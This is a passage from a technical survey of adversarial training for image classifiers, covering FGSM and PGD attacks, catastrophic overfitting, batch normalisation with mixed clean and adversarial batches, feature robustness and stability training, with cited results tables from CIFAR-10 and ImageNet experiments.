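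FGSM training also fails in a way that the training loss doesn't show, called catastrophic overfitting. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from x instead of a random point, the trained network had 0% accuracy under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed such a run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become so curved inside the box that the gradient at x no longer pointed towards harmful copies, and training continued on copies that were no longer adversarial.

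Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the copies more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the box, which removes that variety, and robustness barely changed (50.64% against 50.48%). They argue that the random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did almost as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%). Neither change fully solves the problem, and with a budget of 10/255 the random-start version also ended at 0%.

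### Why random changes do so little

A linear score is enough to show the difference. Let $z = w\cdot x + b$, so that a perturbation δ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. The worst change within an L-infinity budget gives every term the same sign and moves the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

With random signs the terms mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its standard deviation is

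$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}\,.$$

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every weight has size 0.01, and the budget is 8/255. The worst-case perturbation changes the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. With random signs, the change has a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. If the correct class leads by 0.5, an attacker can overturn the decision with little more than half the budget, while a random-sign perturbation at the full budget would have to change the score by about 29 standard deviations.

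The gap widens with the size of the image, because the worst-case change grows in proportion to n and the random change only in proportion to √n. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the ratio is √n, or about 388. The ratio is this large only when the weights are of similar size. If one input carried all the weight, random signs would do as much damage as the worst case half the time.

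Goodfellow and colleagues also used this argument to explain adversarial examples in deep networks, reasoning that these networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that. A network that sets negative values to zero consists of many linear pieces, and the paper reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more of them than a line in a random direction. An image and its adversarial copy usually lie on different pieces. This refutes the claim that the network is exactly linear around each image. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network is approximately linear there, because a path made of many short segments can still be nearly straight. The argument only requires the gradient to remain a useful guide for the length of the step, and FGSM works well enough on undefended networks to suggest that it does.

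*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and shows that these resist random noise if their decision boundaries are not too curved. It also covers attackers limited to a randomly chosen subspace, with bounds that vary smoothly from the random case to the worst case. For a linear score and an L2 budget, an attacker with m of the n dimensions can achieve about √(m/n) of the full effect. With 100 of the 3,072 dimensions, even this restricted attacker can achieve 18% of the full effect, ten times what a single random direction achieves.

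### Average stretch and largest stretch

The same comparison works for a whole feature vector. For a small change δ,

$$g(x+\delta)-g(x)\approx J\delta ,$$

where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every input value. For any such table we can find perpendicular directions in the input space that J stretches by factors $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ and sends to perpendicular directions in the feature space. These factors are the singular values. A change of length ε along the first direction moves the features by $s_1\varepsilon$, and no other change of that length moves them further.

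Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so its expected effect includes all the singular values, while the worst L2 change depends only on the largest:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\xi\|_2^2=\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2, \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_2^2=\varepsilon^2 s_1^2 .$$

To compare the two fairly, we give the noise the same typical length as the attack, σ√n = ε. The noise term becomes ε² times the mean of the squared singular values over all n input directions. If one direction has a singular value of 10 and the other 3,071 have a singular value of 0.1, the worst change moves the features by 10ε, while typical noise moves them by about 0.2ε. A feature-distance loss on noisy copies could therefore look satisfactory for this network.

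Increasing the noise to σ = ε would penalise the features at least as heavily as the worst case, as long as the linear approximation holds, because the sum of the squares is never smaller than $s_1^2$. But for an L2 budget of 0.5, the noise on every pixel would have a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. Noise that strong obscures the image, and the linear approximation fails at much lower noise levels. Raising the weight α of the pair loss avoids this problem, but it also penalises thousands of directions that an attacker would never use.

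For noise augmentation, where the loss compares the noisy prediction with the true label, the result goes back to Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. He expanded a squared-error loss in powers of the noise. The first-order terms average to zero. The second-order terms contain the squared first derivatives of the outputs, together with second derivatives multiplied by the prediction error. At the minimum the second group drops out, because the prediction there equals the average target, up to a correction as small as the noise variance. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without it and adding

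$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

for each image, where $y_k$ is the network's k-th output. The sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. The result requires small noise, plenty of data and a flexible enough network.

Bishop also covers cross-entropy, for outputs that each represent a separate yes-or-no question. Each squared derivative is then divided by y(1 − y). The derivative of such an output itself contains a factor of y(1 − y), so the penalty weights the squared derivative of the underlying score by y(1 − y). This weight is 0.25 for an output at 50% and about 0.01 for one at 99%. Noise augmentation therefore only weakly penalizes sensitivity to noise on images that the network already classifies with confidence.

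Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove the corresponding result for adversarial perturbations. They show that training against PGD that tries to increase the distance between the class scores of x and x' is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian J, which is the largest output change that an input change of size 1 can cause. With L2 norms on both sides, this is $s_1$. The proof requires all allowed copies to lie on one linear piece of the network, and it takes the step size to infinity. In that limit PGD becomes the power method, which repeatedly applies J and its transpose to a vector until the vector lines up with the direction of largest stretch.

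Perturbations of realistic size cross many linear pieces of the network, so the theorem holds only approximately. Roth and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. PGD perturbations lined up closely with the directions of largest stretch, and adversarial training reduced the singular values. Penalising $s_1$ at each training image made networks as robust as adversarial training did. Penalising each layer's weight matrix separately, without reference to the data, had almost no effect. Their main attack was PGD with only ten steps, so the absolute accuracies are probably too high, but the close match between the two training methods supports the theory. They also expect penalising all the singular values to protect less well than penalising only the largest, but they base this on the mathematics and did not test it.

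### Undefended networks under both kinds of change

Wang and colleagues measured the gap on five networks with ordinary training. They perturbed the test images by random signs or by FGSM, in both cases moving each value by the same amount. At a size of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the accuracies were:

| Network | Images | Clean | Random signs | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-layer residual network | ImageNet | 94.11% | 92.88% | 38.53% |
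| OverFeat | ImageNet | 79.44% | 77.62% | 34.85% |
| Residual network | CIFAR-10 | 94.31% | 94.30% | 29.61% |
| Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 95.30% | 95.30% | 25.29% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 93.95% | 93.77% | 20.92% |

(The 94.11% on ImageNet presumably counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest scores.)

Random signs lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks by less than 0.2 points, while FGSM lowered it by 64 to 74 points. Even an FGSM change of one level per value, the smallest that an ordinary image file can store, lowered the 200-layer ImageNet network from 94.11% to 58.33%, but the CIFAR-10 residual network fell only to 92.94%. The linear example predicts a larger drop on ImageNet because its pictures have many more input values, but ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes to confuse.

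These figures overstate the networks' robustness, because FGSM is a weak attack. The 200-layer network's accuracy fell only from 39.43% to 38.53% when the perturbation size rose from 5 to 10. A longer step in a fixed direction eventually stops producing new errors, even though the larger box of allowed perturbations contains every perturbed copy in the smaller one. The 0% accuracy that Salvatore and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network suggests that a stronger attack would leave these networks with little or no accuracy.

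### What the attack tries to increase

The attacks described so far mostly increase the label loss. An attack can also increase the KL divergence between the two predictions or the distance between the two feature vectors, and it need not use the same loss as the training step. Adversarial training uses the label loss for both the attack and the training step, and virtual adversarial training uses the KL divergence for both. Manifold regularised networks use the label loss for the attack and penalise the feature distance in training.

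Whether a gradient attack can start from the original image depends on the objective it maximizes. Suppose the network gives a picture of a 3 the probabilities 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8". The derivative of the label loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is −0.1 for "3" and +0.1 for "8", so the attack lowers the first score and raises the second. For the KL divergence from the prediction on x to the prediction on x', the derivative is the probability on x' minus the probability on x. This is zero for both classes at x' = x, so FGSM would leave the image unchanged. The gradient of the squared feature distance is also zero there. Attacks on either of these two objectives therefore need a random start or another way to find a first direction, such as the power iteration in virtual adversarial training.

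The random start can also lead a KL attack to make the network more confident in the right answer. If the start raises the probability of "3" to 0.95, the derivative for the score for "3" becomes +0.05, and the attack pushes that score up further. This increases the disagreement between the two predictions, but it cannot cause an error. From the same point, a label-loss attack would push the score down.

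A feature-distance attack has a different weakness, because it ignores the head. In the earlier example, the classifier's score for "3" is 3a − 4b and the image has features (3, 1). Suppose the budget allows an attacker to move the features by up to 10 parallel to the decision boundary, or by up to 1.1 straight towards it. A feature-distance attack makes the larger move, which leaves the label unchanged, while a label-loss attack makes the smaller one, which flips it. Training only on the feature-distance attack would reduce movement in the harmless direction until the maximum there had shrunk from 10 to about 1.1.

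This helps justify the mixture of losses in manifold regularised networks. The label-loss attack finds the direction that threatens the decision, and the feature loss penalises movement in that direction. The drawback is that the method no longer minimises the worst case of any single loss. When the attack and training use the same loss, Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst x': for a smooth loss, the weight gradient at that point is also a valid gradient for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues point out that real networks are not smooth and that PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments. The theorem doesn't apply when x' is the worst case for a different loss.

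### Does training on one kind of change protect against the other?

Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training against an attack directly. They trained networks on MNIST with a budget of 0.25 and measured the error on FGSM examples:

| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random signs of size 0.25 | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% |

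Training with noise made practically no difference. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a random perturbation is, on average, perpendicular to any fixed direction, so it often leaves the loss unchanged and sometimes lowers it. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among noisy copies. The 17.9% error rate is probably too optimistic, because the test used the same attack as the training, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training with large perturbation budgets gave no robustness to PGD. The result for noise doesn't have this weakness, because a stronger attack will also break networks that FGSM already breaks.

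Adding more noise hurts performance on the task itself, which limits its use as a remedy. Zheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images of an image-ranking network and applied the ordinary task loss to the noisy copies. The ranking score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2. Stability training therefore applies the task loss only to clean images.

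Noise can protect against attacks if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. Smoothing-based defences classify many noisy copies of each image and return the most common answer, which can provide a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that this makes predictions slower.

The Jacobian predicts that adversarial training should also protect against random noise within its budget, because if the worst change of a given length moves the features only a little, random noise of the same length can't move them further. Fog, blur and changes of lighting are usually much larger than the budget, so robustness within it doesn't determine how the network will respond to them. For example, brightening a picture by a fifth of the full range moves every value by 51 levels, more than six times the budget of 8. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite evidence that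 adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones under some such shifts and worse under others.

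## Adversarial training: comparing the perturbed input with the true label

In adversarial training, the perturbed copy x' keeps the label of x, and the loss measures how badly the network predicts that label from x'. Three papers shaped the method between 2014 and 2017. Their versions differ in how thoroughly they search for x' and in how they use the original image.

### From a weighted sum to the worst case

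Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two label losses,

$$\alpha\,L(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(x',y),$$

where FGSM produces x'. They set α to 0.5 and tried no other values. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary images as well as robustness, and on MNIST they got both. A network with 1,600 units per layer misclassified 1.14% of clean test digits after ordinary training and an average of 0.78% over five adversarial runs.

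For a linear classifier we can write the adversarial loss exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be $z = w\cdot x + b$, so that yz is the lead of the correct class. The worst change within an L-infinity budget lowers this lead by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and the usual loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$ becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| - yz\big)\Big).$$

This resembles weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\sum_i|w_i|$ to the loss, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights whatever the lead, while the penalty here becomes small once the lead is large. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the attacker can lower the lead by 0.96. This raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.95 for an image with a lead of 0.5, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an image with a lead of 5.

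Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved the method to ImageNet. Each batch on a machine held m = 32 images, and they replaced k = 16 of them with adversarial copies. The loss was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i,y_i) + \lambda\sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(x'_i,y_i)\Big)$$

with λ = 0.3, so the adversarial half of the batch carried only 23% of the weight. An image and its copy never appeared in the same batch. They also drew a new ε for every image, because networks trained at one perturbation size were robust only at that size.

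Adversarial training seemed to work very well against one-step attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy under these attacks rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But it added almost no robustness to a stronger, iterative attack with the same budget, under which the adversarially trained network had 1.5% accuracy and the ordinary one had 0.7%.

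Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network can do better on attacked images than on clean ones:

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, using the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that networks trained on FGSM examples can classify those examples more accurately than clean images, an effect it calls label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way, so the perturbation contains information about the label, and a network can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the object. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't need the true label and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. The MNIST network of Goodfellow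 and colleagues also leaked labels, but only on 79 of 10,000 test digits.

A leaked label may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect even when the adversarial images were generated without true labels. For some perturbation sizes, the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM copy pointed in slightly opposite directions, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it. Both explanations imply that accuracy is high because the attack failed.

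Mądry and colleagues replaced the sum with a single worst case:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The clean image has left the loss and serves only as the centre of the box in which PGD searches. (Others had already trained small networks on fully adversarial batches in 2015, as Kurakin and colleagues mention.) A separate clean term is unnecessary in principle. Since δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, and making it small makes both small.

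In practice the worst-case loss stays well above zero, partly because adversarial training needs a larger network than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although they could learn the digits with ordinary training.

### How x and x' meet through the label

In adversarial training, the pairing of x with x' matters only while we make x', because the search starts near x and x' inherits its label. If we then shuffled the adversarial copies in a batch, so that each photograph was paired with the copy of another, none of the three losses would change as long as every copy kept its own label. A loss that compares the predictions or features of each pair would change a great deal, because it might now compare a horse with a truck.

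The shared label pulls the two predictions together. If the network gives the correct class at least 90% on both x and x', the two predictions can't differ by more than 10 percentage points on any class. But robust CIFAR-10 networks are usually much less confident, so the label enforces agreement only loosely. If the correct class gets 60% on both images, the remaining 40% could go to "dog" for x and to "deer" for x', and the label loss would be the same as if the two predictions agreed.

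### One training step

In the CIFAR-10 setup of Mądry and colleagues, a single update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, and crop and flip them at random.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run seven steps of PGD from there to raise the label loss.
4. Run the network on the finished x', compute the cross-entropy with the true label, and update the weights with its gradient.
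5. Discard x'. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point against the new weights.

The update in step 4 treats x' as a constant, even though x' depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiable perturbations, which let training account for the attacker's reaction to changes in the weights, but found them much less effective as a regulariser.

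For the earlier picture of a 3, the model gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and the derivative of the label loss with respect to the score of "3" is −0.1. If the attack lowers the probability to 0.6, the derivative becomes −0.4. The adversarial copy then has four times the effect on the scores during the update, even when the two images have equal weight in the loss.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with one-step attacks can fail suddenly, as in the run described earlier, where accuracy under PGD dropped to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this failure using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at x and the gradient at a random point x + η in the box. A value of 1 means that the gradient points in the same direction at both points, so a single step approximates the worst-case perturbation well. During the collapse, average alignment fell from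 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not find individual filters to blame, so they proposed a general remedy, GradAlign, which adds to the loss a multiple of

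$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\;\nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big).$$

This is also a pair loss with a random copy, but it compares gradients instead of predictions or features. On CIFAR-10 it prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255. Training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the loss requires differentiating a gradient. By the count of passes given earlier, five-step PGD takes roughly as long, so this loss gives up much of FGSM's speed advantage.

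*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines how the weights change during the same event. Its author, Chao Pan, retrained a network with FGSM and saved the current weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout.

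Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but robust accuracy dropped by 69–77%. Training does not repair the damage because the loss is almost flat in the direction that would restore robustness, so its gradient barely moves the weights that way.

The remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each epoch and to reset the weights to their average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four did with them. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with resets was 50.45%, against 47.99% for GradAlign in the same benchmark. Even a short delay can make the reset fail. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed it by an epoch, by which time the averaged weights had deteriorated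 too, and the network finished at 7.94%. Four runs without a collapse are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

Resetting doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights. It works with a loss that Pan designed for the purpose, which applies the label only to the clean image and uses x' through the difference between the two images' class scores. Under the grid in the first section, this loss counts as comparing predictions, so the method with the best fast result in this benchmark is not adversarial training in the narrow sense. Other remedies change the attack itself, and *SORA* (2026) groups several of them into methods that add randomness and methods that adapt the step size.

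### Batch normalisation on mixed batches

Batch normalisation is a layer that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. For each channel, it computes

$$\hat x = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. At test time the layer uses running averages of μ and σ from training. The result for one training image therefore depends on the other images in its batch, which creates a difficulty when half of them are adversarial.

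Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixing clean and adversarial images in every batch. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that this advice was costly. They trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet and attacked them with 2,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 16/255:

| Training batches | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial images, shared normalisation | 20.9% |
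| The same, with a loss that pulls the paired class scores together | 23.0% |
| Adversarial images only | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial images, separate normalisation | 38.3% |

These figures are not comparable with AutoAttack results, because the attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any error. The rows can still be compared with each other. Removing the clean images nearly doubled robust accuracy, and so did keeping them but giving them separate normalisation layers. Xie and Yuille concluded that clean and adversarial images come from two different distributions, and that one μ and one σ can't describe both. The separate layers came from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which used them to improve accuracy on clean images.

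Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the parts of the layer to test this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| What clean and adversarial images have separately | Used at test time | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared layers | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
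| Statistics, scale and shift | Adversarial layers | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Clean layers | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Scale and shift only | Adversarial set | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | Clean statistics | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

With shared layers, the network looks robust under PGD but fails under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Separating either the scales and shifts or the statistics removes most of the problem at this budget. At 16/255, separate scales and shifts gave 23.43% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 10.64% for separate statistics, so the learned parameters matter more when the task is harder.

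A second experiment is harder to reconcile with Xie and Yuille's explanation. Zhang and colleagues normalised the adversarial images with the statistics of the clean ones, and vice versa. Robust accuracy at 16/255 hardly changed (22.40% against 22.51%). If mismatched statistics were the cause, the swap should have lowered it substantially. Zhang and colleagues instead propose that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks that compete for the same parameters.

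Separate layers for clean and adversarial images require a choice between them at test time. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that we don't know which kind an incoming image is, and that an attacked image is almost always misclassified if it goes through the clean layers. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) avoids the choice by using the clean layers during training but not at test time. Xie and Yuille also describe normalising each image separately, so that the rest of the batch doesn't affect it. Mądry and colleagues train only on adversarial images, which avoids mixing the two kinds.

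### Does a label loss improve the features?

The label loss acts on the feature extractor g only through the head. With a linear head, the gradient of the loss on x' with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g(x')} = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,w_k ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. For the picture of a 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, this is $0.4\,(w_8-w_3)$. A training step therefore tends to move the features of x' along $w_3-w_8$, straight away from the decision boundary. No term pulls g(x') towards g(x), and the features remain free to move in directions that the head ignores. This targets the feature margin better than a plain feature distance does, but it leaves open whether g becomes more stable in general, which a developer needs if someone will later attach a different head.

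Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, tested exactly this. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed its last layer, froze the rest and trained a new last layer. Robust accuracy is under PGD at 8/255:

| Training of g | Training of the new head | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
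| Adversarial | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

An adversarially trained g keeps most of its robustness under a head trained without adversarial examples, though the head still accounts for 5.5 points. An ordinary g stays vulnerable no matter how the head is trained. These results are good evidence that a label loss improves the feature extractor, and they fit the earlier argument that g limits the classifier's robustness and the head determines how close the classifier gets to that limit. The figures would probably be lower under AutoAttack, and the new head in this table learns the same ten classes g was trained on. Xing and colleagues report similar results after pre-training on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

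They also offer a theory of why it happens. In their model, an image is a mixture of d underlying factors, of which only about k are present, plus a little noise. The hidden units of a two-layer network stay at zero unless their input is strong enough, and a unit is "purified" if it responds to a single factor. Suppose an image contains fur but no wheels. If the units are purified, the wheel unit is off, and a small perturbation can't switch it on. If one unit responds to both fur and wheels, the fur switches it on, and the attacker can then change the score by adding a faint trace of wheel.

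The damage from an L2 attack of length ε is about ε times the length of the score's gradient. With purified units, only the k present factors contribute, so the gradient's length is of order √k. If each unit mixes up to m factors, this can rise to order √(mk). For k = 10 and m = 9, that is 9.5 instead of 3.2. Many networks, purified or not, come close to the lowest possible clean loss, so ordinary training does not favor the purified ones. The adversarial loss is close to its minimum only if almost all units are purified, and then a new head trained on clean data is robust too.

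The theory assumes sparse factors, a special activation function and fixed weights in the second layer, and it describes the best solutions but doesn't show that training finds them. Its link to real networks is mostly visual, in that each first-layer filter of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 contains fewer colours. The experiment with the new heads supports the prediction about inherited robustness but doesn't show that purification causes that robustness.

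In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) compared the features of clean and attacked images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ordinary supervised learning and with two contrastive methods, which learn by comparing pairs of images. They compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of feature vectors have the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall scale.

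After standard training, the clean and adversarial features differed substantially, especially near the end of the network. Adversarial training made them much more similar under all three learning methods. Larger training budgets increased the similarity further, particularly in the late layers. Networks trained with different methods also became more similar to each other.

Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that greater similarity near the end of the network improves robustness. Their data show that the two are correlated, but the causal direction is less clear. The late features determine the predicted class, so a network that keeps its predictions under attack will almost inevitably have similar late features. CKA also describes the arrangement of a whole set of images, so it doesn't measure whether an individual g(x') stays within the feature margin of its own g(x). The new-head experiment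 is stronger evidence for better features because it measures how useful they are.

In the networks with fully separate normalisation layers, clean and adversarial images pass through the same convolutional filters, yet robust accuracy is 46.19% with one set of normalisation layers and 0.10% with the other. A developer who reuses a robust g and lets the normalisation layers adapt to clean images could therefore lose much of the robustness without changing any filters.

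### The price in clean accuracy

The linear example also shows why robustness lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a faint texture, spread over all 3,072 inputs, adds 0.5 to the lead of the correct class on a typical image, while an attacker can use the same weights to lower the lead by 0.96. Ordinary training keeps the texture because it helps on average. Under the worst-case loss, its net contribution is −0.46, so adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it. The network then misclassifies some clean images that it could have classified correctly only by using the texture.

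In 2017, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel found on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026 has a clean accuracy within 1.6 points of that 95.2%, although a network of the same size would probably score higher with ordinary training. The leaderboard model also classifies about three quarters of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained 2017 network classified fewer than half correctly under twenty-step PGD, a weaker attack. Across the leaderboard, however, the average loss in clean accuracy is still close to that of 2017.

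Some of the progress needs no extra data. In the benchmark Pan uses, a ResNet-18 trains on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs. Multi-step adversarial training gives 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and averaging the weights raises this to 50.49%. A multi-step run takes about two hours, while Pan's faster method takes 1.05 hours. ResNet-18 reaches only about 27% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on Tiny-ImageNet.

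Larger networks and more training images presumably account for most of the remaining 25-point gap between the small network and the CIFAR-10 leader. Zhao and colleagues describe two sources of extra images: collected unlabelled pictures, and synthetic ones from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. On ImageNet, Xie and Yuille found that adding layers beyond the usual 152 barely helps ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy was still improving at 638 layers.

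## Stability training: comparing the two predictions

Stability training applies the label only to the clean image x. Zheng and colleagues make the copy x' by adding Gaussian noise to x, and this copy affects training only through a comparison of the network's two outputs. In the shared objective, $L_0(x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{pair}}(x,x')$, the pair loss is a distance $D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$ that suits the type of output. Zheng and colleagues searched for the best α between 0.001 and 1.

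Noise augmentation instead applies the task loss to x' as well. Zheng and colleagues found that this lowered their image-ranking score by up to 31%, which they describe as underfitting. Noise hides some of the fine detail that separates similar pictures, so a network that has to rank noisy images correctly learns to do without that detail, even on clean images. The stability term also discourages reliance on fine detail, but its weight α can be set to make this effect as weak as necessary. They report no such weight for the augmented network, so a smaller share of noisy images might have lowered the score less.

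### Image search

For image search, the network turns each picture into an embedding, a vector of 64 numbers scaled to length 1. It learns from triplets: a query image q, a similar image p and a less similar image n. The task loss is

$$L_0 = \max\big(0,\; m + \|f(q)-f(p)\|_2 - \|f(q)-f(n)\|_2\big),$$

which is zero once n is further from q than p is by at least the margin m. The stability loss is the distance $\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2$, with separate noise for each image in the triplet. The fixed length of the embeddings rules out the trick of shrinking all features to make the distances small. Collapse doesn't pay either, because identical embeddings for all images would give every triplet a task loss of m.

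Such embeddings can be used to find near-duplicates, pairs of images whose embeddings lie closer together than some threshold. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 650,000 images paired with distorted copies and 900,000 pairs of different images from the same search query. Stability training increased the share of JPEG copies within a distance of 0.1 of the original from 76% to 86%. With the threshold set so that 98% of flagged pairs were true duplicates, the stability-trained network found 3% more of the JPEG duplicates. With the threshold set for 99.5%, it found 1% more of the thumbnail duplicates.

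The ranking test used 14,000 triplets labelled by people. The score is the number of correctly ranked triplets minus the number of incorrectly ranked ones, counting only triplets with an image among the 30 closest results:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,312 | 7,368 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 7,286 | 7,360 |
| Thumbnails | 7,160 | 7,172 |
| Random crops | 7,298 | 7,322 |

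The gains are at most about 1%. Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network scores higher on distorted images than the ordinary network does on the originals, but this is not true for thumbnails.

### ImageNet, and which layers changed

The improvement was larger for classification. Zheng and colleagues used Inception, the family of networks that includes GoogLeNet, and tested it on ImageNet photographs at two levels of JPEG compression:

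| Test images | Top-1, ordinary | Top-1, stability | Top-5, ordinary | Top-5, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 88.3% |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label has one of the five highest scores. On the original photographs, the differences are within the statistical error of 0.3 points. At quality 10, where compression visibly damages the picture, stability training recovers 6.8 of the 16.7 points of top-1 accuracy that the ordinary network loses. Training never used compressed images as x', so robustness to Gaussian noise carried over to a different kind of distortion.

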